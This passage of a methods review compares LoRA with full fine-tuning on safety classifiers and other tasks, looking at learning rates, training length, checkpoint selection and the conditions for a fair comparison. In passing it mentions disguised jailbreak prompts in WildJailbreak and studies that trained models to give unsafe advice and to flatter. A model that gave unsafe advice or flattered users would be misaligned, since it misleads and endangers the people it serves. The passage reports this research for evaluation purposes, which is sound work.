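A quarter of the original rate was best for both methods, but the original rate had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. In a repeat of the main test at the selected rates, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. The interval for full fine-tuning's score minus LoRA's was −0.75 to 0.00 points, so the two were equivalent even with a margin of 1 point. LoRA's standard deviation fell from 1.99 to 0.65 points, so the original rate had also made its results more variable.

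LoRA's scaling may explain why the borrowed learning rate was too high. Alderete and colleagues multiplied the LoRA update by α/√r = 64/√16 = 16, whereas the original formula, α/r, gives a multiplier of 2 with the common choice of α = 2r. With a larger multiplier, a training step of the same size changes the model more.

### Answer format and unfamiliar prompts

The decoder produced its answer in one of three ways: through a new output layer, by generating the word "safe" or "unsafe", or by generating that word followed by a one-sentence reason. A larger model wrote the reasons for the training prompts. Alderete and colleagues also tested the models on three other prompt collections. WildJailbreak contains synthetic prompts, many rewritten to disguise a harmful request. ToxicChat contains prompts from real users, and OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that look harmful. Each table cell gives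 full fine-tuning first and LoRA second, at the original learning rates.

| Model and answer | Aegis 2.0 (in-distribution) | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, new output layer | 84.6% / 82.6% | 69.6% / 63.8% | 82.4% / 79.1% | 27.1% / 37.9% |
| Decoder, new output layer | 80.8% / 78.0% | 56.5% / 54.5% | 77.1% / 75.4% | 53.3% / 61.7% |
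| Decoder, generated word | 81.3% / 78.7% | 57.7% / 55.7% | 77.8% / 76.8% | 45.7% / 66.0% |
| Decoder, word and reason | 82.6% / 82.7% | 68.7% / 69.0% | 86.3% / 84.5% | 34.2% / 29.1% |

Training on answers followed by reasons raised LoRA's in-distribution accuracy by 4.0 points and closed its gap with full fine-tuning. Because the reason comes after the answer, it can't affect the answer at test time and must have helped during training. Replacing every reason with the same sentence, matched to the average length of a reason, gave no gain. Using reasons written for other prompts with the same label gave 60% of the 4.0-point gain.

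Some of that gain may also come from the learning rate. Halving LoRA's rate raised the accuracy of the decoder that generated only one word by 1.7 points, which reduces the benefit of reasons to 2.3 points. The researchers didn't retrain the version with reasons at the lower rate or search for full fine-tuning's best rate on the decoder.

On WildJailbreak, the fully fine-tuned encoder led LoRA by 5.8 points, more than five times the standard error estimated from the variation between runs. Its advantage on OR-Bench is less certain, because LoRA's share of wrongly flagged prompts had a standard deviation of almost 20 points. But all these results come from the original learning rates, one of which was clearly bad for LoRA. The finding of equivalence covers only in-distribution accuracy, so it is unknown whether the encoders with tuned learning rates are equally robust.

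Changing spaces and quotation marks in the Aegis 2.0 prompts left the encoder's gap at 2.0 to 2.2 points, while writing the prompts in capitals widened it to 6.3 points. On the decoder with a new output layer, capitals turned full fine-tuning's lead of 2.8 points into a deficit of 2.9. The same simple change to the input can therefore favour different methods on two closely matched models.

### Learning rate

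The best learning rate depends on how sharply the loss curves. Near a minimum, the loss for one parameter w is roughly ½λw², where λ is the curvature and w is measured from the minimum. A training step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. A rate of 1/λ reaches the minimum in one step, while any rate above 2/λ moves w further away with each step.

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, measured this curvature for several versions of LoRA. For PiSSA, the LoRA variant from the radar experiment, it was about ten times as high as for ordinary LoRA, and the best learning rate was about ten times lower. The choice of rate can therefore decide which of the two looks better. These are accuracies on mathematics problems for Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters:

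| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00011 | 15.7% | 19.5% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |
| Best rate for each method | 20.5% | 20.7% |

In their experiments, the tuned methods' best scores were usually within one or two points of one another. Yet 46 of the 64 earlier papers on LoRA variants they examined reported results at a fixed learning rate. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, He and colleagues likewise found, in over 3,000 experiments, that LoRA and its variants were more sensitive to the learning rate than to other settings.

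Both comparisons cast doubt on results obtained with the same learning rate for every method, such as Steele's on calibration and Chelouche and colleagues' on radar, although neither comparison tests robustness. Rathore and colleagues also used one learning rate for every method. If it suited LoRA, it was probably too high for full fine-tuning, which could explain part of LoRA's lead on Llama 3.1.

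### Length of training

Alderete and colleagues scored their models four times during a single pass through the data. On the decoder with a new output layer, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 0.7 points after 4,000 examples, 1.0 after 8,000, 2.9 after 12,000 and 2.8 at the end. A researcher who stopped after 8,000 examples might have called the methods equal.

Longer training doesn't necessarily change how well a given level of in-distribution learning transfers. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained language models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. The two rates lay close to a line on the probit scale. Changing the length of training, the learning rate or the weight decay mostly moved models along this line, much as Miller and colleagues had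 found for accuracy.

In Li and colleagues' attacks on images and Farina and colleagues' tests of CLIP, adversarial robustness and accuracy on new classes fell late in training while ordinary accuracy held up or rose. Comparisons of fine-tuning methods on those tests therefore depend heavily on when training stops.

### Where LoRA is attached, and its rank

LoRA can add a few small matrices to the attention layers or large ones throughout the network. Alderete and colleagues cite earlier work in which LoRA on only the query and value matrices of a 7-billion-parameter model fell short of full fine-tuning, while LoRA on every linear layer matched it.

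Which layers are trained can matter more for transfer than whether the update is low-rank. For one 14-billion-parameter model, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the slopes for LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training the whole network, so the unsafe behaviour spread less to other subjects. Excessive flattery, however, spread equally well from early and late layers. Training only the last layers could also limit the transfer of a useful skill.

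The effect of rank depends on the other settings. LoRA's original formula scales the update by α/r, which shrinks as the rank grows unless α grows with it, so a test of several ranks with α fixed also changes the strength of the update. When Lee and colleagues kept α equal to r and tuned the learning rate, PiSSA was up to 1.7 points worse than ordinary LoRA at ranks of 32 or below, but 0.3 points better at rank 256. A high enough rank can give LoRA more trainable parameters than full fine-tuning, as it did in Kim and colleagues' tests of CLIP.

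### The output layer

Awadalla and colleagues found evidence that generating the answer preserves more robustness than adding a new output layer, but they trained on at most 1,024 examples. In the prompt-safety experiment, which used about 29,000 examples, switching from a new output layer to a generated word raised in-distribution accuracy by less than a point with either method. On WildJailbreak the gain was 1.2 points with both methods, although the two versions of the decoder read different amounts of each prompt.

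The output layer may therefore matter mainly when training data are scarce.

### Choosing checkpoints and settings

Chen and colleagues showed that choosing checkpoints on the test set inflates scores. When the test data come from a new domain, researchers must also choose whether to take validation data from the old domain or the new one.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measures how much the choice of training settings matters, using 45,900 trained networks. It compares nine training methods on seven image datasets, training on several domains at once and testing on another. Ordinary training minimises the average error over the training domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns features for which the same output layer works best in every training domain. In Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets, the images are coloured digits, and the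 relation between images and labels changes from one domain to another.

| Data for choosing the settings | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, IRM | All seven datasets, ordinary | All seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

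On Colored MNIST, IRM looks no better than ordinary training when the researcher chooses settings using the training domains, but almost 12 points better when the researcher uses the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider test-domain selection a valid benchmark, because a developer facing an unfamiliar domain has no labels from it. They limited this kind of selection to 20 choices of settings per method and didn't allow early stopping. They recommend that anyone proposing a method also specify how to choose its settings.

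They didn't compare PEFT with full fine-tuning, but the same problem arises in that comparison. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy on the fine-tuning task alone wasn't enough to identify the best settings for CLIP. Vu and colleagues chose checkpoints by their performance on the new language, which favours a method whose robustness fades during training. Awadalla and colleagues chose PEFT models by their performance on SQuAD.

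### What a fair comparison would require

Both methods would start from the same pretrained weights and use the same examples and the same kind of output layer. The researchers would search each method's learning rate and training length separately, with equal effort, and check that the best values didn't lie at the edge of the search range. They would choose settings on in-distribution data and separately report results for any settings chosen on shifted data.

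The number of runs should depend on how much the results vary. If both methods have a standard deviation of 2 points, three runs of each give a 90% interval of about ±3.5 points for the difference between their means, which is too wide to settle a two-point difference. Fifteen runs of each narrow the interval to about ±1.2 points.

The researchers would also test checkpoints from throughout training and either plot robustness against in-distribution accuracy or compare checkpoints at equal accuracy. They would repeat this for new domains, new classes where the model allows them, and attacks fitted to each model. For calibration, they would report the ECE, average confidence and accuracy on every test set, before and after fitting each model's temperature on in-distribution data.

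None of the experiments below met all of these conditions:

| Study | Conditions met | Main shortcomings |
|---|---|---|
| Alderete and colleagues, prompt safety | Equal search of learning rates on the encoder, 15 runs | Tests on shifted data only at the original rates |
| Chen and colleagues, GLUE and SuperGLUE | Separate data for choosing checkpoints, 10 or 20 runs | No shifted data |
| Lester and colleagues, question answering | Equal accuracy on SQuAD, six shifted datasets | Three runs, possibly different starting weights |
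| Awadalla and colleagues, question answering | Whole trend, 15 shifted datasets | Mostly one run per model |
| Li and colleagues, attacks on images | Whole curves, attacks fitted to each model, new image styles | One kind and strength of attack |
| Syed and colleagues, robots | Learning rates tuned for each family of methods, five kinds of change | Same number of passes for every method |
| He, Chen and Zhu, calibration | Five runs, shifted data for three tasks | Learning rate tuned only for PEFT, unequal accuracy |

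Only He, Chen and Zhu measured calibration, so even the better-controlled accuracy comparisons don't show whether the two methods' confidence is equally reliable.
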